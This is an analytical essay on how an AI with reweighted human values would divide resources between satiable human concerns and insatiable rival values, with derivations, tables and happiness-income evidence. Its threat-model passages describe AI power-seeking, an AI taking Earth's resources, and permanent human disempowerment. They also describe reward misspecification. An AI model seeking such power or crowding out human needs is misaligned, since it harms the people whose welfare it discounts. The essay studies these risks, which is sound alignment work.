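# Satiable and insatiable values in an AI with reweighted human values

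## What satiable and insatiable values are, and why the difference matters for a reweighted AI

A satiable value can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources. An insatiable value still gains noticeably from more resources, however much an agent already has. Philosophers and AI safety researchers use the distinction when they ask what would happen to people if an AI far more capable than humanity pursued goals close but not identical to human ones.

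A reweighted AI shares every human value but disagrees with people about how much each one matters. It might care much more than people do about the number of happy lives in the universe, and much less about the safety of people now alive. Some hold that people would still do well under such an AI. A civilization that can use the matter and energy of many stars would need only a small share of them to meet most human needs, so the AI could meet those needs in full even if it gave them low priority. Others reply that if the AI has any value that more resources would always serve better, it will devote everything it can to that value, including the resources people live on.

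### Objectives as weighted sums

Both positions are easier to compare with a simple model of what the AI is trying to do. Suppose that it maximizes a sum:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v measures one component of value, such as people's safety or the number of happy lives. Each w is a weight that sets how much that component counts relative to the others. The AI picks the future with the largest total among those it could bring about, so it will give up some of one component whenever the weighted gain in another outweighs the loss.

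A weight is meaningful only relative to a choice of units. An objective that counts happy lives one at a time with a weight of 1 leads to the same choices as one that counts them in thousands with a weight of 1,000. So saying that an AI gives safety a tenth of the weight that people do is informative only if both objectives measure safety in the same way.

The sum is an idealization, since nobody has written down the full list of human values and people disagree about the weights. But the model separates two errors that people conflate when they speak loosely of "slightly wrong values."

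### Changing a weight and leaving a component out

A reweighted objective has the same components as human values but gives them different weights, all above zero. An objective with an omission lacks at least one of those components.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot with limited resources whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. Under further conditions (roughly, that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough), people's welfare falls below any given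 level.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and they value the plain sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If zero is the lowest possible level, an objective that counts only revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

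If the designers restore the missing attributes but give each a tenth of its proper weight, the optimum moves to about 7.0 for revenue and engagement and 0.7 for diversity and well-being, a total of 15.5. By this measure, reweighting is barely better than omission, because each attribute in the example adds value at a constant rate, so 0.7 of community well-being is worth only 14% as much as 5. If 0.7 were enough to provide nearly all the value of well-being, the designers would have lost almost none of it. How much value a reweighted objective preserves therefore depends heavily on whether a small amount of each underweighted attribute is enough.

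Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, that getting some human values into an AI is different from getting all of them in at a low weight. They imagine an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It would steer toward a future where the same "best" day repeats forever. They do not expect this to happen, since engineers who could get everything else right could probably also stop the AI before it went ahead. An AI with a few recognizably humane drives might have either kind of objective, but only the one that includes every human value is a reweighting.

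An objective can also go wrong when something is added to it. People want many things, such as money, largely as means to other ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent whose objective gives a little credit for such a means. In its main example, the real goal offers a large reward, M, but pursuing it commits the agent to spending a very long time in another state, which lowers its average reward. The agent can average M/20 by staying at the intermediate goal, so it stays there. A component that should have had zero weight now determines its behavior. This falls outside the reweighting hypothesis as defined here, though at first glance it could look like a small error in the weights.

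Some experimental evidence on wrong weights comes from small agents of an earlier generation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents trained on nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID response, an Atari game and blood-glucose control). Four of the nine were what the paper calls misweightings, with the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Only one of those four, a traffic objective that penalized lane changes too lightly, lowered true performance in the main comparison, while four of the other five objectives did, including one that ignored the political cost of COVID restrictions. This seems to mildly support the view that wrong weights do less harm than other mistakes. However, when an agent was trained for longer on one of the apparently harmless misweightings, in the Atari game, true performance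 rose at first and then fell. Nine cases is also a small sample, and none of these agents had anything like a surplus to divide.

### Satiable, insatiable, bounded and linear

Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as their example of a satiable want in *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air stop thinking about it and don't keep stockpiling canisters. The desires for wealth and the acclaim of one's peers are somewhat less satiable. The least satiable of their examples is the wish to make the world better. They hope that someone who kept seeing easy ways to improve the world would keep taking them for a long time.

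A satiable want can still be strong. It can dominate behavior while it is unmet, then have almost no influence once it is met. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, makes a related point about hunger. Food is cheap today and hunger is compatible with being a good person, yet almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do it.

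In the model, satiable and insatiable components differ in marginal value, the value that the next unit of resources adds. A satiable component's marginal value starts high and drops close to zero once the AI has devoted a small part of the available resources to it, while an insatiable component's stays noticeable at any scale the AI can reach.

People often confuse boundedness with satiability. A component is bounded if it has a maximum possible value. For example, a component worth x/(x + k), where x is the amount of resources spent on it and k is a constant, can never be worth more than 1. It reaches half of that at x = k and 99% at x = 99k. If k is the resources of one city, the component is satiable for any spacefaring civilization. If k is the resources of a billion galaxies, an AI could spend everything within its reach and still have reason to want more. The component is bounded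 in both cases, so knowing that an AI's values are bounded is not enough to tell whether they are satiable.

A component is linear in resources if twice the resources give twice the value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an essay that sorts ethical views by how much achievable value varies with resources, gives a standard example, total utilitarianism, which adds up well-being across everyone who exists. On this view, enough happy people can produce any quantity of value. If each happy life takes about the same resources to support, value rises in proportion to resources, and the millionth galaxy is worth as much as the first. The essay also allows for views on which value grows more slowly than resources but without bound, though it considers bounded views with such slower growth more plausible.

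### The claim that people would still do well

The optimistic argument closely resembles an earlier one about public policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked how machine superintelligence should change the priorities of governments and other powerful actors. They call values "resource-satiable" if a small fraction of a very large economy could almost fully satisfy them. One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. Paying for it with 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

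They also describe a social planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about animal welfare. The planner permits factory farming while the economy is poor but eventually discourages it as the economy grows. Once the economy is extremely wealthy, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, provided the planner cares "at least a tiny little bit". Bostrom and colleagues call the corresponding policy goal epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, because they think the important thing is that generosity is not zero.

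Put a reweighted AI in the planner's place and the argument runs as follows.

1. Human concerns satiate. Beyond some level, more resources add almost nothing to them.
2. Reaching that level costs little by the standards of an advanced civilization.
3. The AI's objective gives these concerns some weight above zero.
4. The AI has far more resources than they need. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of stars that humanity could reach at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, assuming very advanced spacecraft and no rival civilizations.

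The conclusion is that the AI will satisfy human concerns almost completely and use the remaining resources for whatever else it values.

The argument also needs a condition that Bostrom and colleagues attach, which is that the weaker values face no direct opposition and compete with the stronger ones only for resources. If something else in the AI's objective counted against people living as they choose, wealth would not remove the conflict. One feature of the meat example may also not carry over to the AI. Growth helps the animals because consumers' own wants become less pressing as they get richer, but a rival component of the AI's objective that is linear in resources would never become less pressing.

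### The objection from one insatiable preference

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about insatiable preferences because, they argue, one is enough to make a whole set of preferences insatiable. For example, a satiable preference for oxygen and an insatiable preference for improving the world together form an insatiable set. An AI might have many goals and be able to meet nearly all of them with the output of a single nuclear power plant, but it would still prefer to use the rest of the universe's resources if it had even "one not-perfectly-satisfied preference". The more complicated its goals, the more likely it is that at least one of them is insatiable.

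On this view, abundant resources elsewhere do not protect people, because the AI can take both Earth and the stars. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of chimpanzees, whose habitat humans destroy without malice and despite already having plenty of land.

Insatiability also affects whether an AI would seek control at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that near-absolute power will tempt most agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value, unless seeking it has serious downsides or their prospects without it are already very desirable. An AI with only satiable components might well have very desirable prospects without such power. One insatiable component makes that much less likely, since most of what the AI values would still be outside its control.

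### Why both can be true

The objection seems right about the set of preferences as a whole. But an insatiable AI, which would always like another unit of resources, could still give people enough in total to do well. For example, it could set aside one star for humanity and use 10¹⁸ others for its own projects.

The oxygen example shows this, since someone with an endless wish to improve the world still goes on breathing. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the AI, because a person who stopped breathing could not improve anything, whereas a powerful AI could probably pursue its other aims without people. The AI's weight on human concerns would therefore have to be enough on its own to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that leaving humanity alone would not take much of an AI's resources, but they add that it would take some, so the AI would need a reason to do it. A reweighted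 AI has such a reason by hypothesis, but whether that reason is strong enough remains in dispute.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defends a version of the claim with much weaker assumptions. Training on human data, or partly successful alignment, might make AIs care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. People would probably save the octopuses from extinction if doing so took trivial resources and carried no risk. This is an argument that humanity would survive, but without control of its future.

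The dispute depends first on how an optimizer divides resources between satiable and insatiable components, and in particular on the cut-off weight below which a component gets nothing. It also depends on which human wants are satiable, since some people want things that no fixed allocation would supply, and on what an AI would give up by leaving humanity its share, including any delay or danger to its other plans. Favorable answers to these questions matter little if the AI's small concern for people is of the wrong kind, such as a wish to preserve them in a form they would not choose. The argument also has to hold when the AI is unsure of its success, takes gambles or faces rivals. Even if people do well, some value is lost when the surplus goes to something they would not have picked, and the size of that loss matters too. Finally, present AI systems offer some evidence on whether the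 preferences that training produces satiate at all.

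## Working out how an optimizer divides resources between the two kinds of value

The simplest version of the problem has one satiable human component, one linear rival and a fixed stock of resources, R. The AI spends x on human concerns and R − x on the rival, and picks the x that gives the largest total value.

### Deriving the human share

Let human concerns be worth w(1 − e^(−x/c)). This is zero when the AI spends nothing on people, and it climbs toward w, the value of satisfying them completely, as x grows. The constant c sets the scale on which they satiate. Spending c meets 63% of human concerns, 3c meets 95% and 7c meets 99.9%. The rival is worth λ per unit of resources, however much it already has. So the AI maximizes

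w(1 − e^(−x/c)) + λ(R − x)

The first unit of resources adds w/c if it goes to people and λ if it goes to the rival. If w/c is no larger than λ, the AI has no reason to spend even that first unit on people. Later units would do even less for people, so it spends nothing on them. The cut-off weight is therefore cλ.

If w is above cλ, the AI spends on people until the next unit would do equally well on either side. By the time it has spent x, the marginal value of human concerns has fallen to (w/c)e^(−x/c). Setting this equal to λ and solving for x gives

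x = c · ln(w/(cλ))

The fraction of human concerns that remains unmet, e^(−x/c), is then cλ/w. (If R is smaller than this x, people get all of it.)

For example, let R = 1, λ = 1 and c = one trillionth. This value of c is only an illustration, since what people would actually need is a separate question.

| Weight on human concerns (w) | Resources people get (x) | Fraction of human concerns unmet |
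|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6c | one trillionth |
| 10⁻³ | 20.7c | one billionth |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8c | one millionth |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9c | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3c | 10% |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.7c | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² or less | 0 | 100% |

If the weight falls by a factor of a billion, from 1 to 10⁻⁹, people lose a thousandth of what they care about. They lose all the rest if it falls by another factor of a thousand. Each tenfold cut removes the same 2.3c of resources, but the early cuts remove units that added almost no value, while the last removes the units people need most.

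We can also use the unmet fraction to work out how close the AI is to the cut-off. An AI that leaves one part in a million unmet has a weight a million times the cut-off. Life under an AI that leaves 10% unmet might look tolerable, but its weight is only ten times the cut-off at which people get nothing.

### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The exponential is convenient, but real human concerns may satiate differently. Suppose each unit of resources adds w/c up to a hard satiation point c, and nothing after that. If w is above cλ, the AI spends exactly c and people get everything they want, but if w is below cλ, they get nothing. The same happens if spending on a need adds no value until it reaches c, as with an atmosphere that is either breathable or not.

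Reweighting leaves more human concerns unmet when the curve flattens more slowly. With x/(x + c), the bounded form from the previous section, the unmet fraction is the square root of cλ/w. A weight of one millionth then leaves a thousandth of human concerns unmet, compared with a millionth under the exponential, and a weight of 10⁻¹¹ leaves 32% unmet. Satisfying people also takes far more resources. At w = 1 they get about a million times c, though this is still only a millionth of everything. The cut-off is cλ for all of these curves, but the reason is slightly different for the breathable-atmosphere kind, where the AI compares w with the value λc that the whole package of resources would produce elsewhere.

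If the AI's objective lists several human concerns separately, each has its own weight, scale and cut-off. Suppose three concerns each have a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, again with R = λ = 1. One that satiates at a scale of 10⁻¹⁴ ends up 0.01% unmet, one with a scale of 10⁻¹² ends up 1% unmet, and one with a scale of 10⁻⁹ gets nothing. So a reweighted AI might feed and protect people very well and still give them none of the things that require more resources per unit of weight.

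### Whether abundance helps

The formula for x does not include R, so if the AI's resources double, people get the same amount as before and the whole increase goes to the rival. An AI with a weight below the cut-off gives people nothing, whether it controls one galaxy or a billion. If the rival is linear, this leaves a gap in the optimistic argument, because an AI could have far more than people need and still not share with them.

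Economists call an objective of this kind quasilinear, meaning linear in one good and with diminishing returns in the others. An AI above the cut-off weight gives all its resources to people if it has less than c·ln(w/(cλ)) to spend, so nobody could distinguish it from an AI with no rival value. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought, similarly argues that if people with quasilinear preferences struck a deal today, they might get most of what they want from the goods with diminishing returns. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants would be linear and much harder to satisfy.

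Abundance does help if the rival has diminishing returns. Suppose the rival is worth λ·ln(R − x), so that each doubling of its resources adds the same amount. It is still insatiable, but its marginal value is now about λ/R, which falls as R grows. As long as x is small compared with R, putting λ/R in place of λ gives

x ≈ c · ln(wR/(cλ))

and a cut-off weight of about cλ/R. With λ = 1, c = one trillionth and w = 10⁻¹³, people get nothing at R = 1. At R = 1,000 they get 4.6c, and only 1% of their concerns go unmet.

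In general, the cut-off is c times the rival's marginal value when the rival has all the resources. If the rival's value grows as the square root of its resources, a hundredfold increase in R lowers the cut-off tenfold, but if it grows linearly, increasing R doesn't change the cut-off.

A standard exercise from radio engineering shows the effect. TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, a teaching page on constrained optimization, shows how a transmitter should divide 4 units of power among four channels with noise levels of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5. Every channel has diminishing returns. The best division is 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 units, respectively, and the noisiest channel gets nothing until total power passes 7. An option that receives nothing from a small budget can therefore receive a share of a larger one, but only because the returns from the better options fall as they receive more.

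*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how a great expansion of resources could ease conflict, lists satiable desires among the factors that help, because they make further gains lose value faster. That seems right for parties whose desires do satiate, but it is no reason to expect less conflict with a party whose strongest remaining desire is linear in resources.

Abundance can come from more resources or from better technology, though, and the two affect the formula differently. More matter and energy increase R, while better technology changes c and λ. If the AI learns to meet human needs with a tenth of the resources, c and the cut-off both fall tenfold. If it learns to produce a thousand times as much rival value from each unit of resources, λ and the cut-off both rise a thousandfold. Progress of this second kind could hurt people under a reweighted AI without any change in its values.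 In the worked example, it would raise the unmet fraction at w = 10⁻⁶ from a millionth to a thousandth, and at w = 10⁻¹⁰ people would go from having 99% of their concerns met to having none met.

Forethought sees nothing incoherent in a rival value that is linear in resources. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies as collector's items. Forethought expects that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of them will go to whichever preferences diminish most slowly, which need not be altruistic. As a rough check, it estimates that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence, as Forethought says, but it suggests that the wants that take over as people get rich have so far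 not been mainly charitable.

### What a weight is measured in

In the worked example, the rival can never be worth more than 1, because R and λ are both 1. So w is the value of fully satisfying human concerns relative to giving the rival all the resources. Even a weight of one millionth is generous on that scale, because the AI then cares as much about satisfying people as about a millionth of all its resources, which is a million times c.

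Weights can also be set per unit, which gives a very different impression. Suppose there are ten billion people, the rival component counts additional happy lives, and the AI could use the resources c to support ten trillion such lives, a thousand for each existing person, perhaps because digital minds take few resources to run. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem extreme. If the AI counts every life equally, whether or not it already exists, satisfying everyone alive is worth ten billion. This is below the cut-off, cλ, which is ten trillion, so existing people get nothing.

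This AI gives each existing person exactly the same weight as anyone else, so it does not undervalue them in any ordinary sense, but it finds a way to produce what it values with fewer resources. It would have to count each existing person as more than 1,000 of the new lives to get past the cut-off, and as 100,000 to leave only 1% of their concerns unmet.

With the same numbers, suppose someone says that an AI gives human concerns "a hundredth of the weight" of the rival. If they mean that each existing person counts for a hundredth as much as a new life, the AI is a factor of 100,000 below the cut-off, and people go extinct. If they mean that satisfying people completely is worth a hundredth of the most the rival could ever attain, each existing person counts for as much as ten trillion new lives. Only one part in ten billion of human concerns then goes unmet, which is close to paradise.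 The weight per person differs between the two readings by a factor of 10¹⁵.

I think much of the disagreement about small weights comes from this ambiguity, so I will test it on a real argument. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that sparing humanity would require a powerful AI to give up so little that even tiny preferences about people would outweigh the incidental gain from taking more resources.

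That holds if "tiny" means small compared with everything the AI could achieve but still above c/R, which is a trillionth in the example. It does not follow if "tiny" means that the AI cares only a little about each existing person compared with each life it could create.

The same problem arises in the discussion of *When Goodharting is optimal*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong considers an AI that is unsure which of several reward functions its designers meant, and that maximizes their probability-weighted sum. Multiplying a reward function by 100 gives it as much influence at 1% probability as the original would have at 100%, so an arbitrary choice of scale can decide what the AI does. Armstrong proposes rescaling all the reward functions before adding them up, though he considers none of the standard methods fully ideal. One option raised in the comments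 is to make each function range from 0 to 1.

Rescaling in that way favors people. It also makes abundance helpful even against a linear rival, because if the rival's maximum stays at 1 while R grows, each unit of resources must be worth less. But an AI that values each happy life at a fixed amount would not rescale its values when it discovered another galaxy. It is unclear whether an AI's learned values would rescale or stay fixed in this way.

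The choice of units affects how far above the cut-off human values place human concerns. It doesn't affect the factor by which an AI reweights them, since a thousandfold cut is the same in any units. Most people would presumably refuse to trade everyone alive for a somewhat larger number of happy strangers, so in the example their values are above the cut-off. It is much harder to say whether they are above it by a factor of ten or a factor of a trillion, and that factor determines how much reweighting people could survive.

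### Four combinations

So far the human component has been satiable and the rival insatiable. The other combinations turn out quite differently.

| Human component | Rival component | Who gets what | Where additional resources go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Satiable | Both are almost fully satisfied once resources are large compared with both scales | To both, with little effect once they are nearly satisfied |
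| Satiable | Insatiable | Above the cut-off, people get enough for most or nearly all of their concerns; below it, nothing. The rival takes the surplus | All to the rival if it is linear; almost all if it has diminishing returns |
| Insatiable | Satiable | The rival gets its fill and the human component takes the surplus | Almost all to the human component |
| Insatiable | Insatiable | If both are linear, the one with the higher return per unit takes everything; if both have diminishing returns, they can share | To the winner, or to both |

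Naval search theory offers a model of the case with two satiable components. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) presents results that B. O. Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946 on how to divide a search for something like a submarine or a downed pilot between two areas. A searcher who moves partly at random keeps crossing water already covered, so the chance of finding a target in an area follows the same exponential curve as human concerns do above. Suppose the areas are the same size and the target is in one of them with 90% probability. The best plan is to search only the likelier area until the searcher has swept a total of 2.2 times its size, then split any further effort equally between the two.

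The cut-off weight therefore falls exponentially as an AI's resources grow. If both components satiate on the same scale and the AI has 20 times that scale in resources, human concerns need only about two billionths of the rival's weight to get a share. The optimistic argument is strongest here, but it still depends on the rival's scale being small compared with the AI's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI that can be satisfied may not be easily satisfied, and that one content with a single galaxy might not leave people the rest.

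When the human component is the insatiable one, the formula applies with the roles reversed. If the AI then lowers its weight on human concerns by a factor of a million, the rival value gains only 13.8 times its own satiation scale in extra resources. People barely notice the loss if that scale is small. If everything else in the AI's objective satiates, the surplus goes to what people want. An insatiable value is therefore a threat to people only if it competes with their concerns.

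The division is most lopsided when both components are linear. If one returns 1.01 per unit of resources and the other 1.00, the optimizer gives everything to the first. Armstrong's post illustrates this with a robot that is unsure whether it earns reward for each turn in the left square or for each turn in the right square. If it considers the left square even slightly more likely, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. When Armstrong gives both rewards mildly diminishing returns, the robot keeps going back to both squares.

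The shape of the constraint can also make the result less extreme. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the underweighted attributes still got something because the limit applied to the sum of squares, so a small amount of any attribute used up very little of the limit. In the model here, a unit of resources taken from one use adds a full unit to another, which is probably closer to how an AI would divide matter and energy.

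When both components have diminishing returns, their weights determine the proportions in which resources are divided. Singh et al. (2026), who study how trade-offs between efficiency and fairness change with the amount of resources, explain such effects through homogeneity, which describes how a function's value changes when all its inputs grow by the same factor. Doubling the input of a square root, for example, multiplies its value by about 1.4. If both components grow as the square root of their resources and the human one has a tenth of the rival's weight, people get about 1% of the resources, whether the AI has one planet or a billion galaxies. Any component with a weight above zero gets something, since the first unit given to a neglected component is worth an enormous amount.

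In all four cases, resources are assumed to serve one component at a time. Forethought describes a partial exception it calls a hybrid good. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. But Forethought doubts that such compromises would achieve much between two linear views, because the most efficient way to produce value by each view's standards is likely to be highly specific.

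### What crowding out at the margin means

In the case at the center of the dispute, human concerns are satiable and the rival value is linear. Once the AI has given people c·ln(w/(cλ)) units of resources, it spends every further unit on the rival value.

The human share of total resources therefore shrinks toward zero as R grows, but the amount people receive does not. If w = 1 and R rises from 1 to 1,000, people's share falls from 27.6 trillionths of the total to 27.6 quadrillionths, and they are as well off as before. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that one unsatisfied preference would absorb "all of the universe's remaining resources" is true in the model, but the remaining resources are those the AI has not already found a better use for, and above the cut-off weight, providing for people is a better use.

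On balance, the AI also prefers to leave people their share. At w = 1, taking it all back would lose the AI almost a full unit of value and gain it less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ units. The AI is close to indifferent only about the last unit of resources in the share, which by construction is worth the same to it whether people keep it or the AI takes it.

The arrangement is much less secure closer to the cut-off. At w = 10⁻¹¹, the human share is worth about four times as much as the rival use of the same resources, and at 2 × 10⁻¹² only about 1.4 times as much. The AI would then abandon the arrangement over quite small additional losses. Suppose leaving people alone also caused a fixed loss, such as a delay to the AI's other plans, worth one billionth of everything it could achieve. The weight needed to protect people would rise to slightly more than one billionth, about a thousand times the original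 cut-off.

### Utilities with a distant bound

One might reply that a coherent agent cannot have linear rivals, because coherent utilities must be bounded. There are serious arguments for this premise. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* describes an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery that gives a 1/2 chance of a baseline outcome, a 1/4 chance of the first in the series, a 1/8 chance of the second and so on. Christiano regroups the prizes to show that an agent who always prefers a mixture of better prizes to a mixture of worse ones must prefer this lottery to itself. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, who constructs an infinite sequence of bets that each look favorable to an agent with unbounded utility but together guarantee it a loss.

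Neither argument quite proves that value must be bounded. Several commenters on both posts would rather restrict the lotteries an agent has to consider, so that extremely good outcomes are always unlikely enough to keep the expected value finite. Even if the premise is right, it does little to help people, for two reasons.

A bound on the whole objective does not change how an AI divides resources when it knows what the results will be. A comment on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* suggests making utility bounded by adding up welfare as usual and then passing the total through a bounded increasing function, such as the arctangent. The new utility has a maximum, but the division that gives the largest total also gives the largest arctangent of that total. The cut-off therefore stays the same, and only the AI's attitude to gambles changes.

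The other is that a bound on the rival component may be too far away to matter. Suppose the rival has the same bounded form as before, My/(y + K), where M is its maximum value and y is what the AI spends on it. If K is 100 times R, the total the AI can reach, spending all of R on the rival lowers its marginal value by only 2%. The cut-off weight is then also 2% lower than it would be for a linear rival whose first unit is worth the same. If K equals R, the cut-off is a quarter of what it would be for the linear rival. For the cut-off to be a million times lower, K would have to be about a thousandth of R.

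In the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, one reader objects that a bound at any practical level looks like indifference to scale, while a bound at some astronomically large number is indistinguishable in practice from having none. The author replies that the bound is very high, above their hopes for humanity even in futures where superintelligence goes well, though probably not wildly higher. An AI with a rival value bounded at that level would satisfy the coherence arguments, but it would treat the resources people live on in almost the same way as an AI whose rival value was linear.

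## Deciding which human wants can be satisfied with limited resources

The calculations so far assumed that human concerns satiate at a scale set by a single constant, c. But people want many things for themselves and those close to them, and some of these wants may keep growing however much people have. We can sort these wants by how much would be enough to satisfy them, whether satisfying them depends on having more than other people, and whether new technology raises the amount needed.

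### Absolute and relative needs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying them makes them superior to others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he thought people might satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, perhaps with a working day of about three hours, if a century of growth made them eight times better off.

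Incomes in rich countries did rise several times over, yet most people there still work far more than three hours a day. Relative needs could be the reason, but so could technology, which has given people things to want that nobody could want in 1930, such as brain scans and cheap flights to other continents. Keynes's two classes leave out wants like these, which don't come from rivalry but still grow as more becomes possible.

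Economists call goods positional when people value them for their rank. If ten neighbors each want the largest house on the street, nine will be disappointed however big the houses are. Each of the ten could use any amount of resources to get ahead, but the group gains nothing when every house doubles in size. The group would therefore lose very little if a reweighted AI declined to supply ever larger houses, because an AI with exactly human weights could not satisfy all ten either.

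### Whether happiness levels off as income rises

Surveys of income and happiness come closest to testing satiation directly. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), by Andrew Jebb and colleagues, used answers from more than 1.7 million people and found that their evaluation of their lives stopped rising at about $95,000 a year. According to Gallup, which ran the surveys in 164 countries, positive emotions leveled off at a household income of $60,000, and stress, worry and sadness stopped easing at $75,000. The thresholds varied from place to place. Jebb also told Medical Xpress (2018) of a small decline at the highest incomes, and suggested that people at that level start comparing themselves with others.

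Later work makes it doubtful that happiness is very satiable. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to settle a disagreement between the first two. Kahneman had found with Angus Deaton that happiness stopped rising with income at or below $90,000 a year. Killingsworth had found no plateau when he prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to report how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income well past $200,000, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain.

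When they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, they found a plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. In that group, unhappiness eased as income rose to $100,000 and then hardly changed, perhaps because money does little to relieve heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness seemed to rise faster above $100,000 than below it. The older survey didn't show this because it asked yes-or-no questions, and people with high incomes already gave the happy answer 89% of the time. The emotional thresholds that Jebb and colleagues found may have the same flaw, since they come from questions about things like enjoyment and smiling.

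The effect is small, though. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, a difference of four doublings. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites some earlier studies of American time-use data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

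There is less evidence about the very rich. Killingsworth has since compared about 33,000 American workers with millionaires and Forbes 400 members surveyed in earlier studies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports that low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, while the wealthiest groups scored close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between wealthy people and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. But this comparison combines separate surveys, so some of the difference may come from who took part in each.

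Happiness rises much more gently with wealth when millionaires are compared within a single survey. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analyzed two samples of about 2,000 people each, from 17 countries. In one, people worth over $10 million were happier than those worth $1 million to $1.9 million, but average scores across all wealth bands ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. In the other, the gains began at $8 million and were just as modest.

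### What a logarithmic curve implies

*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of how much life satisfaction rises with income, based on about 1.5 million responses from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents placed themselves on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them. Other things equal, people with twice the income placed themselves about 0.3 points higher. Studies of Chinese twins and Swedish lottery winners found effects of similar size, so the relationship probably doesn't exist only because happier people earn more.

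A logarithmic want is insatiable in the sense used here, because another doubling always helps. But each doubling takes twice the resources of the one before, so the next unit helps less and less. To see what this does to the division of resources, suppose human concerns are worth w·ln(1 + x/c) and the rival is still worth λ per unit. The AI spends on people until the next unit adds only λ:

w/(x + c) = λ, so x = w/λ − c

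The cut-off weight is cλ, as it was for the exponential curve, but the result above the cut-off is quite different. With R = λ = 1 and c at one trillionth, as in the earlier illustration, a weight of one millionth now gives people about a millionth of all resources. That is a million times c, compared with 13.8c under the exponential curve. Yet it yields only half of the value they would get from all the resources, because ln(10⁶) is half of ln(10¹²). Under the exponential curve, the same weight left only one part in a million of the want unmet.

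If human wants are logarithmic, the loss from reweighting never becomes negligible. Well above the cut-off, each tenfold cut in weight reduces people's resources tenfold. That is a loss of 3.3 doublings, or about one point on the ladder at the Gallup rate. People could be vastly richer than anyone alive today and still have far less than they might have had. Whether that counts as doing well depends on which comparison one cares about.

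Trusting the curve that far would be a mistake. The average respondent was at 5.5, so at 0.3 points per doubling, reaching the top of the ladder would take 15 doublings, or about 33,000 times the income. Only one respondent in a thousand had an income above $372,600. Within the range the data cover, Oparina and colleagues find that the logarithm slightly underpredicts how well most richer people rate their lives, which is the opposite of satiation. Among millionaires, the slope looks flatter than logarithmic. We can infer little from either result about someone with the resources of a planet.

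The top of the ladder question's scale also rises as technology makes better lives possible, so someone whose circumstances have improved greatly might still answer 7. Unchanged scores over time could therefore mean either that people had all they wanted or that they had started to want more.

### Wanting more and wanting more than others

Richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but populations do not always become happier as they grow richer. This is the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin, who proposed it in 1974. A simple formula shows how relative needs could produce it:

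happiness = a·ln(own income) + b·ln(own income ÷ average income)

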